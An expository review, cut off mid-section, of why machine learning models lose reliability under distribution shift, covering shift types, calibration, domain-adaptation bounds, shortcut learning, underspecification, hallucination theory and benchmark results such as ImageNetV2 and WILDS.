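# Reliability failures of machine learning in new settings, and whether generative models share them

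## What it means for a learned system to be unreliable

Machine learning builds computer programs from examples. To build a program that detects disease in chest X-rays, a developer collects X-rays that doctors have already labelled and runs a procedure that adjusts the program until its outputs match the labels. The developer doesn't have to write out the rules that separate healthy X-rays from diseased ones. Hospitals use programs built this way to estimate which patients will deteriorate, and lenders use them to estimate which borrowers will default. A learned system is unreliable if it performs worse in use than it did in its developers' tests, or if its performance varies in ways they could not have predicted from those tests.

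Many examples come from medicine. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes models that lose accuracy on images from MRI scanners not used in training, and systems for diagnosing pneumonia or retinal disease that do poorly on data from other hospitals. Most of this evidence concerns programs that output one number or one category. People now give some of the same work to large generative models, which write text and carry out whole tasks, and it is unclear how far the older findings apply to them.

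### Fitting and testing a model

A training set holds n pairs (x, y). The input x might be a patient's age, blood pressure and laboratory results, and the outcome y whether the patient developed sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model is a function f that turns x into a prediction, and a loss function L puts a number on how far f(x) lies from y. Training looks for the f with the smallest average loss over the examples:

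(1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* calls this average the empirical risk. Developers care about the true risk, which is the expected loss over all the cases to which they will apply the model. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) explain in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* that, with enough examples, the empirical risk approaches the true risk if the examples are independent draws from the same probability distribution P(x, y) as the future cases. A model that does well on the examples will then also do well on the future cases.

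The training average is usually too low, because the procedure chose f to fit those very examples. Developers therefore set some examples aside, usually at random, and score the finished model on them. This held-out test can detect a model that has merely memorised its training set. But the held-out cases come from the same hospital, the same years and the same record-keeping as the training cases, so the score estimates performance for that source only. Collecting more of these cases reduces the margin of error but gives no information about how performance would differ at another hospital. For an accuracy of 90%, the margin is about 0.6 percentage points either way with 10,000 held-out cases and about 0.2 with 100,000.

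*Environment and Distribution Shift* describes an extreme case of the problem. A startup wanted to develop a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly, even on held-out samples, by picking up differences in age, hormone levels, diet or alcohol consumption. Those differences would mostly vanish in a clinic, where the patients with and without the disease are both older men.

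The remedy in clinical research is external validation, which means testing a finished model on data from a place or period not used to build it. Researchers at the University of Michigan did this with the Epic sepsis model, a commercial warning system. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* (Wan, Caffo and Vedula, 2022) distinguishes two properties that such a test might establish. A model is reproducible if it still performs well in a new sample from the same population, and transportable if it still performs well in a different but related population.

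### Three kinds of shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data behind a model and the data that reach it in use. Data from the training source are in-distribution, and data from a different source are out-of-distribution. The joint distribution of inputs and outcomes factors in two ways,

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y),

and the usual names for shifts depend on which factor moves.

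In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, while the chance of each outcome for a given input, P(y|x), stays fixed. One example is surgery during the first wave of Covid-19. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms*, which followed a model for predicting deaths around surgery, reports that the hospital performed fewer elective operations, its patients had worse scores on the scale anaesthetists use to grade physical condition, and the case mix moved towards departments with more urgent work. For lending, *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives the example of rising wages, which slowly undermine a model that rates borrowers by income. This is covariate shift only if a given income still implies the same risk of default. If prices have risen along with wages, it probably does not, and the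 shift is of another kind.

Label shift is a change in how common each outcome is, P(y), while the features that accompany each outcome, P(x|y), stay the same. For example, a disease may become more or less common while looking the same in those who have it. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) points out that a pandemic does this to hospitals. The effect on diagnosis can be large. If a symptom is five times as common among the ill as among the well, a patient with the symptom has about a 5% chance of being ill when 1% of patients are ill, and a 36% chance when 10% are. In lending, Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, found that 15.6% of loans from the online lender LendingClub made in 2013 ended in default, compared with 23.3% of those made in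 2016. They decline to say why. The public data contain only loans that had reached an outcome, and loans that go bad early reach one sooner than loans repaid on schedule, so some of the rise could come from how the data were selected.

Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), the relation between inputs and outcomes, that a change in the base rate cannot explain. Label shift also changes P(y|x), as the symptom example shows, but only by as much as the new base rate implies. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* gives the example of certain patchy opacities on a chest X-ray, which radiologists would have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 but might now label Covid-19 pneumonia. *DriftSurf* (2020) gives an example from lending. Lockdowns put millions of people temporarily out of work, raised their debts and ran down their savings. A model from before the pandemic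 would rate them as bad risks, although the same figures were now much less predictive of whether they would repay.

Real shifts are seldom so pure. Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022), in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, measured the mixture in credit records of Brazilian consumers from August 2019 to May 2020. Their yardstick was the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which is zero when two distributions coincide and grows as they separate. It has the convenient property that the total shift splits exactly, in either of two ways:

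KL(x, y) = KL(x) + KL(y|x) = KL(y) + KL(x|y)

The inputs drifted from the start, as people's use of credit changed with the economy. From February 2020, changes in the outcomes and in their relation to the inputs made up a larger share of the total drift, as the outcomes being predicted fell in the first months of the pandemic. Maia Polo and colleagues speculate that payment holidays and lower interest rates were responsible.

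Unmeasured causes also make the categories harder to separate. Wan and colleagues describe a comparison between people in the general population and patients whom doctors had referred to sleep clinics. Predictive performance differed between the groups even when members of the public were matched to the patients on every measured characteristic, because nobody had recorded everything that leads to a referral. They therefore drop the requirement that P(y|x) stay fixed in covariate shift. The stricter definitions are still useful, mainly because each kind of shift has a different remedy. Under covariate shift, developers can reweight the training examples to resemble the new inputs, provided the training data contain at least some examples of each kind of input. Under label shift, they can substitute the new base rate if they can find it. Concept shift generally requires new labelled examples.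 *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) notes that no method can withstand arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes.

### Measures of performance

A hypothetical disease alarm screens 1,000 people on a ward, where 10% have the disease, and 1,000 people at a walk-in clinic, where 2% do.

| Setting | Ill, alarm | Ill, no alarm | Well, alarm | Well, no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
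| Ward | 80 | 20 | 90 | 810 |
| Clinic | 16 | 4 | 98 | 882 |

Sensitivity is the share of ill people for whom the alarm sounds, which is 80% in both places. Specificity is the share of well people for whom it stays silent, which is 90% in both. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alarms that are correct, which is 80 out of 170 (47%) on the ward and 16 out of 114 (14%) in the clinic. The difference between the two rows is a pure label shift. It leaves sensitivity and specificity unchanged but makes the alarm much less useful to the clinic's staff.

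A change in prevalence alone cannot change a model's sensitivity or specificity, which gives a rough check on claims about real shifts. Wan and colleagues give a model for deep vein thrombosis (a blood clot, usually in the leg) as an example of label shift. Doctors developed the model in specialist care and then tried it in primary care, where its sensitivity and specificity both fell. The patients in the two settings must therefore also have differed in how the disease, or its absence, showed itself.

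Counts also convey the size of a loss in performance better than summary scores do. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* gives an example of 100 consecutive admissions to intensive care, 11 of them with sepsis. A model trained on admissions from 2008 to 2010 would miss one more case of sepsis and raise seven more false alarms in 2017 to 2019 than in its own period. The number of alerts alone is much weaker evidence that a model has become less reliable. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the share of patients who triggered a sepsis alert each day rose from 9% to 21% around the arrival of Covid-19. The patients may also have been sicker, and positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are correct) depends on how many of them had sepsis.

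Sensitivity, specificity and PPV depend on the alarm threshold the user sets, but the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. The AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because it uses only the order of the scores, it does not measure calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is calibrated, about 40% of the patients it gives a 40% risk go on to have the outcome.

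A model can keep ranking cases equally well while its predicted probabilities become less accurate, as happened with LendingClub loans. Shoeibi and colleagues trained three types of model on loans from 2013. AUROC was between 0.61 and 0.65 on held-out 2013 loans and between 0.62 and 0.66 on 2016 loans, so the ranking was weak but steady. Yet the predicted default rates for 2016 missed the observed ones by 7 to 8 percentage points on average. Shifting every prediction by the same constant on the log-odds scale cut the error to between 0.5 and 3 points, but choosing that constant required the 2016 outcomes, which a lender would not have had at the time. A lender who only wanted to pick the safer half of its applicants would have noticed little difference, but one who set interest rates from the predicted probabilities would have set them too low across all its loans.

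For language models, researchers often report the gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, cites work in which this gap followed different patterns across tasks and model sizes, so higher in-distribution accuracy did not guarantee higher out-of-distribution accuracy. Effective robustness is meant to adjust for in-distribution accuracy. It measures how much more accurate a model is on shifted data than its in-distribution accuracy would predict.

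### Generative models and the meaning of "new"

A generative model is trained to produce content such as text, images or computer code. A large language model (LLM) is a generative model for text. Its developers first train it on an enormous amount of writing, much of it from the web, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. They then train it further to give helpful answers. To produce a reply, the software computes a probability for each possible next token, picks a token, usually with some randomness, and repeats. An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps using tools, such as a web browser or a clinic's booking system. Because an agent's actions affect what it receives next, an early mistake can shift its later inputs.

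In principle, the definitions of shift still apply to an LLM, with x as the prompt and y as an acceptable reply, but they are hard to use without knowing the training distribution. A hospital model is trained on admissions from known wards and years, so anyone with access to those records can check whether a new patient resembles them. An LLM is trained on a large part of the public web and other material, which developers rarely disclose in full, so outsiders often cannot tell whether an input is out-of-distribution.

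*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) acknowledges the difficulty and avoids it by training a small model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories generated by the language model GPT-4 and so presumably free of typos. The researchers then added one typo to each of a varying share of the words in the test stories. They could be fairly sure that the typos were new to the model, but the result concerns only a toy model. The paper also treats unusual styles of language, and prompts written to defeat a model's safety training, as out-of-distribution, which gives some idea of how broad the term is.

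A domain may be new to a generative model in three senses. The content may be unseen, such as a court ruling from last week or a company's private files. The format may be unseen, as when familiar content has typos, an odd layout or reordered answer options. The use may be unseen, as when the training data includes dozens of cardiology textbooks but no example of anyone managing a cardiology ward's waiting list over a month. Good results in one sense are weak evidence about the others, so a model that handles last week's ruling well may still make mistakes when answer options are reordered.

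Tests of unseen content are vulnerable to contamination, which is the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data. A developer who holds back a tenth of a hospital's records knows that they stayed out of training, but nobody can be as sure of excluding a published exam from web data, because the data may also contain copies, translations and discussions of it.

### Six failures, and what could show them

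A system that did well in testing can turn out to be unreliable in at least six ways.

- Loss of accuracy under shift. The error rate rises with a new place, period or population. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) splits such a loss into a part from more of the hard but familiar cases, a part from changed relations between inputs and outcomes, and a part from cases that were rare or absent in training.
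- Shortcuts. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not where people use the model. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a roadside detector for cars whose developers added training images from a game engine. The engine drew every roadside with the same texture, the detector came to depend on it, and on real roads it failed.
- Brittleness, a large change in output caused by a change in the input that should not matter. In 2018 researchers got an image model to classify stop signs as speed-limit signs by putting a few stickers on them.
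- Poor calibration, as with the LendingClub predictions.
- Leaky evaluation. Information that should have been out of reach gets into the test. Contamination is one form. Another is look-ahead bias, the use, in a test of past forecasting, of information that became available only later.
- Variation between runs. The same system, given the same task twice, succeeds once and fails once.

These problems overlap. A shortcut often causes a loss of accuracy, and leaky evaluation is a fault in the test that hides the other five.

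No single kind of evidence covers all six. Theory can prove what follows from stated assumptions, for instance that no method can detect a swap of all the labels from the inputs alone, but not how often those assumptions hold. Experiments suit brittleness, shortcuts and variation between runs, because the experimenter can change one thing, or nothing, and compare the outputs. They don't show how often the same change occurs in practice. Validation on real records measures lost accuracy and poor calibration at the sites and dates in the sample, and can expose leakage if the records postdate the model. It often leaves the cause open, as it did for LendingClub. Trials with doctors, traders or other users are the best way to learn whether a model's errors reach the final decision, but they are slow, and the model may be obsolete before the results appear. Case reports establish that a failure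 can happen outside the laboratory, but they rarely include how often nothing went wrong, and the cause may never be known. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, uses Google's model for predicting flu outbreaks from search queries as a cautionary example. The model worked at first, but by 2013 it was predicting twice as much flu as there was. Changes in how people searched, some caused by Google's changes to its own product, seem to be part of the explanation. Google ended the project in 2015 and has released few details.

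## Theory: why a good test score does not carry over

A held-out test covers only the source of the training data, so predicting how well a model will perform in a new setting requires an assumption about how that setting relates to the source. Theorists have studied such assumptions mostly for classifiers, and more recently for language models.

### A bound on error in a new setting

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a model can do after a shift. They consider models that answer yes or no, such as a classifier for pneumonia. A model's source error is its error rate in the setting that supplied the training data, and its target error is its error rate in the new setting. For every model h in the class H from which a developer is choosing,

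target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + λ

A held-out test measures the source error. The distance d depends on how often models in H disagree with one another. Any two models give different answers on some share of cases in the source and some share in the target, and ½d is the largest difference between those two shares over all pairs. A change in the inputs that affects no model's answers therefore adds nothing to d.

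The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single model in H achieves. If λ is small, at least one model in H works well on both the source and the target.

The proof compares h with the best joint model, h\*. Wherever h is wrong in the target, either h\* is wrong too or the two disagree, so the target error of h is at most the target error of h\* plus the rate at which they disagree there. This rate is at most ½d higher than in the source. In the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors. Adding these terms gives the bound.

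Developers can estimate d without labels by mixing records from the two hospitals and training a classifier to tell which hospital each record came from. The worse the classifier does, the smaller the distance. They can't estimate λ this way, because it includes a target error, which can't be calculated without correct diagnoses from the new hospital. A developer who had enough of those diagnoses could measure the model's error there directly and would hardly need the bound.

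Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues published an earlier version of the result in *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation*. They acknowledged that λ is unknown and that d is impractical to compute exactly, so they assumed that λ was small and approximated d. They tried the result on Amazon reviews, using reviews of other products to help tell positive clothing reviews from negative ones. The approximate distance from clothing was 0.34 for kitchen appliances and 0.78 for books. More distant products gave higher error, but the numbers were too large to serve as estimates of the error itself.

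### A shortcut that wins the test

In a made-up example, half of the patients at each of two hospitals are ill, and a model can use either of two features to diagnose them. The causal feature, perhaps a change in the lung tissue, agrees with the diagnosis 80% of the time at both hospitals. The shortcut, perhaps a mark left by the scanner that the training hospital uses for urgent cases, agrees 95% of the time there and 50% of the time at the other. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the two features' errors are independent.

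| | Training hospital | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the causal model | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy of the shortcut model | 95% | 50% |
| How often the two models agree | 77% | 50% |

A developer who picks the model with the best test score will pick the shortcut model, which performs at chance level in the new hospital. A model that used both features would do no better there, because it would learn to follow the shortcut whenever the features conflict. In the training hospital, the shortcut is right in 83% of those cases, so following it is the most accurate way to combine the two features.

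If H contains just these two models, ½d is 27 percentage points (77 minus 50) and λ is 40 points, the sum of the causal model's 20% errors in the two hospitals. The bound on target error is then 5 + 27 + 40 = 72% for the shortcut model and 20 + 27 + 40 = 87% for the causal model. Their true target errors are 50% and 20%. The bound holds for both models, but it is loose, and it is higher for the causal model, which does better on the target. This happens whenever the better model has the higher source error, because d and λ are the same for every model in the class.

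Without any diagnoses, staff at the new hospital could notice that the features now agree only half the time, but they could not tell which feature had failed. If the shortcut had stayed at 95% and the causal feature had dropped to 50%, the unlabelled records would look exactly the same, but λ would be 10 points instead of 40 and the shortcut model would be the right choice. Correct diagnoses for about fifty patients would almost always show which feature had failed.

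### Models that tie on the test

In the example, the worse model has the better test score. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this a structural failure and distinguishes it from underspecification, in which many models do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. If the causal feature had also agreed with the diagnosis 95% of the time in the training hospital, the two models would have tied, and which one the developer got would have depended on chance details of training. The distinction matters for the remedy because switching to the causal model lowers test accuracy by 15 points in the original example but leaves it unchanged when the models tie.

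The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is a standard epidemic model, in which infected people pass on the disease at a rate β and stay infectious for D days. Cases initially grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only that difference. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 days gives the same early growth rate, 0.2 per day, as a β of 0.6 with a D of 2.5 days. Yet about 30% of the population is ill at the peak with the first pair of values, and about 6% with the second. When the researchers started the fitting from different values of D, they got peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

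Neural networks have millions of adjustable values, which leaves far more room for this kind of ambiguity. Training starts from random values, which depend on a number called the random seed. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in the seed. On ordinary test photographs from the ImageNet collection, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The copies that did best on ordinary photographs were not reliably the best on pixelated ones. Still, most of the loss did not come from the choice of seed, since the average copy lost 56 points.

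The same group trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs, again changing only the random starting values at the last stage of training. Two models had nearly identical calibration on the four types of camera in the training data but clearly different calibration on a fifth. A clinic with the fifth camera could not have told from the ordinary test results which model's risk estimates to trust.

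D'Amour and colleagues also mathematically analyze a simplified network in which only the last layer learns. For any one trained network, there is a small shift in the inputs that roughly triples its error but barely affects other networks with the same test error. This shift has to be designed against that particular network, so the result is little help in predicting what would happen in an ordinary move to a different hospital.

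### Why networks learn shortcuts

Underspecification explains why a good test score doesn't rule out a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) tries to explain why training so often finds one. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to chance when the shapes could appear anywhere, because it had learned to classify them by position. A rule based on shape would also have fitted the training pictures, and so would one based on the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller.

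Part of the explanation is the data. Cows usually stand on grass, so a network can label most photographs of cows correctly by detecting grass. The training procedure also contributes, because it rewards any feature that separates the classes. Once the network has learned one simple feature that does this, it gains little under the usual loss function by learning others. The usual optimisation methods also tend towards simple functions. Which functions are simple depends on the network's design. A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position in an image, so it could not have used position to separate the stars from the moons.

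Geirhos and colleagues argue that more data rarely removes shortcuts. Most photographs of cows also show grass, so a model can use the grass to identify the cow, and collecting ten times as many photographs will mostly add more cows on grass. Photographs of cows on beaches would help more, but someone has to think of collecting them. Similarly, some chest X-ray models learned to recognise the hospital where the image was taken.

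The main weakness of this theory is that it identifies shortcuts mostly after the fact. By definition, a shortcut shows up only on different data, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that what counts as the intended rule depends on the observer. Their account makes it unsurprising that a network used position or grass, but it gives no procedure for listing the shortcuts in a new dataset before a network fails.

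### What large-scale pretraining changes

One argument for optimism about pretraining, the first stage of training on a huge general dataset, is that broad data shrinks the distance term. The web contains writing from many hospitals, countries and decades, so a new hospital is less likely to be unlike everything in the training data. Blitzer and colleagues extended their bound to several sources by measuring the distance from the target to a weighted mixture of them. If some mixture resembles the new setting and the developer trains on that mixture, the distance can be small.

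With fixed weights, though, broader training data tightens the bound only slightly. If 1% of the training data comes from settings just like the new one, the distance d falls by only 1%. Any larger benefit has to come from a model flexible enough to treat different kinds of input differently. A more flexible class of models can lower λ, since it may contain a model that works in both settings. But it can also raise d, since it contains more pairs of models that might disagree. We therefore can't tell from the bound whether a bigger model is more reliable.

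A second argument is that users can adapt a language model through the prompt. They can include a few dozen local cases with correct diagnoses, which can change the model's answers even though its internal values stay fixed. In the hospital example, these cases would provide the information that unlabelled records lack. This seems to me the stronger argument, but it holds only if someone suspects that the setting is new and has the diagnoses, and if the model draws the right conclusion from them.

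Experiments by D'Amour and colleagues partly support the optimists. They also tested Big Transfer, a larger image network pretrained on a much bigger collection. Its accuracy on pixelated photographs was 55.5%, compared with 19.7% for ResNet-50. But among copies of Big Transfer that differed only in the final stage of training, accuracy still varied much more on photographs with altered contrast (a standard deviation of 1.9 points) than on ordinary photographs (0.1 points).

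They found something similar in BERT, an early language model, which they pretrained five times, adapting each version 20 times. The adapted copies' sentence-similarity scores correlated with human ratings at between 0.87 and 0.90. But the correlation between a copy's gender associations for occupations and the actual share of women in those occupations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. BERT is tiny by current standards, and repeating the experiment on a leading model would mean paying for its pretraining several times.

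### Facts and goals missing from the text

Some shifts would remain no matter how much text a model was trained on. Suppose two hospitals receive identical referral letters but have different priorities, so one treats a certain kind of letter as urgent and the other does not. Any answer a model gives for such a letter will be wrong at one of the hospitals. If these letters make up 10% of cases at both, λ is at least 10 points for any model given only the letter. Stating the hospital's priorities in the prompt would solve this, provided that somebody realises they are missing.

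Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, work out what such gaps do to estimates of performance. Evaluators who lack labels from the new setting can score a model on labelled texts from the old one, giving more weight to texts that resemble the new ones. This corrects only for differences that appear in the numerical representation of the text. It misses facts outside the text, such as who wrote it, and facts that a human reader would see but the representation has lost. Lin and colleagues assume that, if evaluators could observe all of these facts, the model's expected loss for any given case would be the same in both settings, and that every kind of case in the new setting could also occur in the old one. They then show that

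error in the corrected estimate ≤ s × σ × ν

The available data give σ, which measures how badly the representation predicts the model's loss, and ν, which grows as the weights become more uneven. The strength of the omitted facts, s, is larger when those facts predict both the loss and the difference between settings. Evaluators can guess at s by hiding some known features and seeing how much difference that makes, but they need labels from the new setting to check the guess, much as they do with λ.

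Lin and colleagues tried this on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, using a set of competition mathematics problems and two altered versions of it. The corrected estimate was too optimistic for both versions, and more so for the one that changed the logic of the problems than for the one that changed surface details such as the numbers. But they expected GPT-4.1's training data to include the original problems, so contamination may account for some of the gap. Whether a model was trained on a problem is another fact that the problem's text does not contain.

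They also trained much simpler models to allow for omitted facts. Increasing this allowance improved accuracy in the new setting up to a point, then reduced it. The best allowance was 0.8 for judging the emotional tone of sentences when the writers' intentions had shifted, but 0.06 for detecting hate speech on a different social network. An evaluator would not have known either value in advance.

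### Confident guessing

All the failures so far involve a difference between two settings. Language models also make confident false statements, called hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining would produce these even without such a difference.

They compare writing with a classification task. A classifier receives statements, half of them valid and half of them random errors, and has to tell which are which. Any language model can do this task if its users count a statement as valid whenever the model's probability of producing it exceeds a threshold. Kalai and colleagues set the threshold at 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors, and prove that

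rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is a narrow measure of calibration, the gap between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the threshold and the total probability that the training distribution gives them. The model is fairly likely to produce any error that lies above the threshold. It has given too little probability to any valid statement that lies below, and when δ and V/E are small, most of the missing probability must have gone to errors.

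Birthdays are the clearest case because no pattern predicts a stranger's birthday, and each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. For facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues conclude that a model fresh from pretraining should have an error rate at least as high as the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

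The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, which makes the conclusion stronger, since real text contains many. The proof also requires δ to be small. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is true after pretraining, but later training may change it. Hallucination is not inevitable, because a model that always answered "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, but that model would fail at the aim of pretraining, which is to match the distribution of the training text.

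Developers train their models further, partly to reduce hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues attribute its persistence to grading. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. Guessing would earn it an expected 64 points with 36 false statements, while abstaining would earn it 60 points with none. Developers who select models by benchmark score will therefore tend to select models that guess. If each wrong answer lost a point, guessing would score 28 and abstaining would still score 60. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to stop penalising abstention, because a few extra tests for hallucination would not outweigh those benchmarks.

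One reply is that grading explains why a model answers at all but not why its answer is wrong. Kalai and colleagues report asking DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten attempts it answered two or three, though the correct answer is one and finding it requires no rare fact. Their theory allows for errors that occur because a model represents the problem badly, but better grading would not teach the model to count letters.

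Other remedies seem to work to some extent. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues acknowledge in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the *Nature* version of their paper, that looking up sources, checking answers for consistency and training on human feedback all help. According to *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the original paper, GPT-5 hallucinated significantly less than earlier models but still did so. If most benchmarks still rewarded guessing at the time, as the paper maintains, developers can reduce hallucinations before the grading changes.

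*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) offers one rival account, which treats hallucination as a failure to separate answers that have evidence behind them from answers that do not. Its main test used only 50 items for each of three OpenAI models, and it does not claim that a single principle explains every hallucination. The proof about pretraining seems sound on its assumptions, but it doesn't show how much of the hallucination in current products comes from grading, which is an empirical question.

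### How often the failures happen

These results show that a model can pass its tests and fail elsewhere, but they do not establish how often this happens. Zhao (2026) warns in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, that a bound can be valid but numerically loose, and that a robustness guarantee may assume threats unlike the shifts that occur naturally. In the hospital example, which model is better depends on how often the shortcut agrees with the diagnosis in the new hospital. If they agreed 85% of the time, the developer who chose by test score would have picked the better model.

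Researchers also can't use difficult tests to estimate how often models fail in new settings. Geirhos and colleagues recommend tests that most current models struggle with. Such tests are sensible for finding faults but will exaggerate how common those faults are. A fair estimate needs data from new settings that researchers chose without first checking whether models fail there.

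## Benchmark tests of image classifiers on shifted data

Much of the early evidence about shifted data comes from image classifiers. Photographs are easy to collect and label, so researchers could test thousands of models both on images similar to the training data and on images that differed from it, then compare the scores.

### A second ImageNet test set

ImageNet is a set of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, such as goldfish and throne. Researchers had competed for almost a decade to get the highest score on the same test photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set to see whether classifiers would score as well on new photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took candidate photographs from Flickr that were uploaded around the same time as the originals, and paid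 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to pick out the ones that showed the right object. They then chose ten photographs per category and removed any wrong labels by hand.

Every model was less accurate on the new photographs, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. With 10,000 photographs, chance could account for about one point of the drop.

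Recent models lost slightly less accuracy on the new photographs than older models did. Each point of accuracy gained on the old photographs went with about 1.1 points on the new ones, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. If competing developers had inflated their scores by tuning their models to the old test photographs for years, recent models should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues accept that tuning could still have inflated every score by the same amount, but they think it more likely that the new photographs were harder.

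They tested this by drawing three test sets from the same pool of candidate photographs. All three had correct labels and differed only in how many workers had to agree that a photograph showed the labeled object. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the set whose level of agreement matched the original, 3.2 points lower on a stricter set, and 2.1 points higher on the photographs with the most agreement. That 14-point range is about as large as the accuracy range among all the convolutional networks they tested that outperformed AlexNet.

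*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found a flaw in the matching. Recht and colleagues had measured agreement with as few as ten workers per photograph, so the measurements were noisy. Most Flickr candidates were poorer examples of their category than the ImageNet photographs, so a candidate's high score was more often due to luck than an ImageNet photograph's. Matching on the measured score therefore let in photographs that were less clear than the originals. When Engstrom and colleagues showed each photograph to 40 workers, the workers chose the originals 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7% of the time. After correcting for this bias, Engstrom and colleagues could not explain 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of the 11.7-point drop.

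About 70% of the field's best-known accuracy drop therefore probably came from photographs that people also found less clear. This weakens the claim that classifiers fail on new data from the same source, but it is less reassuring for someone who wants to use a classifier, because nobody filters the photographs it will be given in use.

### Shifts from real applications

The new ImageNet photographs were meant to be as similar as possible to the old ones. For *WILDS* (2020), Koh, Sagawa and colleagues instead collected ten datasets in which the training and test data differ in ways that matter to people who use such models. They chose the datasets with specialists in each field and trained standard models on them. Five of the ten are below.

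| Dataset | Task | What changes | Familiar setting | New setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Find tumours in lymph-node tissue | Hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| iWildCam | Name the animal in a photograph | Camera | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| FMoW | Classify land use from satellite images | Year and region | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments | Group mentioned | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| Py150 | Complete Python code | Codebase | 75.4 | 67.9 |

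The scores are percentages of examples classified correctly, except for iWildCam, where the score combines missed and mistaken identifications and weights all species equally. For FMoW, both figures are for the region where the model does worst. For CivilComments, the 92.2% is an average over all comments, while the 56.0% is for the group on which the model does worst, so part of the gap comes from comparing an average with a minimum.

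Scores may also drop because the new cases are harder for any model. Where they could, Koh and colleagues controlled for this by training a second model on data that included some of the new setting and scoring both models on the same new cases. They did this for the satellite images, so the 16-point gap there reflects unfamiliarity rather than difficulty. The Camelyon17 figures compare slides from different hospitals without this control. However, models in later experiments reached about 95% on the new hospital's slides without training on them, so those slides can't be inherently very hard.

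Koh and colleagues also tried three training methods that use information about where each example came from. One, CORAL, trains a network to represent images from different hospitals in statistically similar ways. On Camelyon17 it scored 59.5%, compared with 70.3% for ordinary training, and the other two methods did not beat ordinary training either. The exception was CivilComments, where a method that concentrates on the group with the highest error raised accuracy for the worst group from 56% to 70%. That method works best when developers know in advance which groups to worry about and have training examples from each, but a hospital that buys a finished model has neither that knowledge nor those examples.

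WILDS doesn't show how common such losses are, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets with large drops. They list several real shifts that they left out because performance hardly fell, including recognizing objects for self-driving cars in new locations and judging the sentiment of Yelp reviews written by new users.

### Confidence under shift

A loss of accuracy would matter less if the model's confidence fell with it, because users could set aside the doubtful cases. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested whether it does. They distorted test photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring them, at five levels of intensity. To measure calibration, they grouped a model's predictions by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. If a model is right 70% of the time when its confidence is 90%, the gap for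 that group is 20 points.

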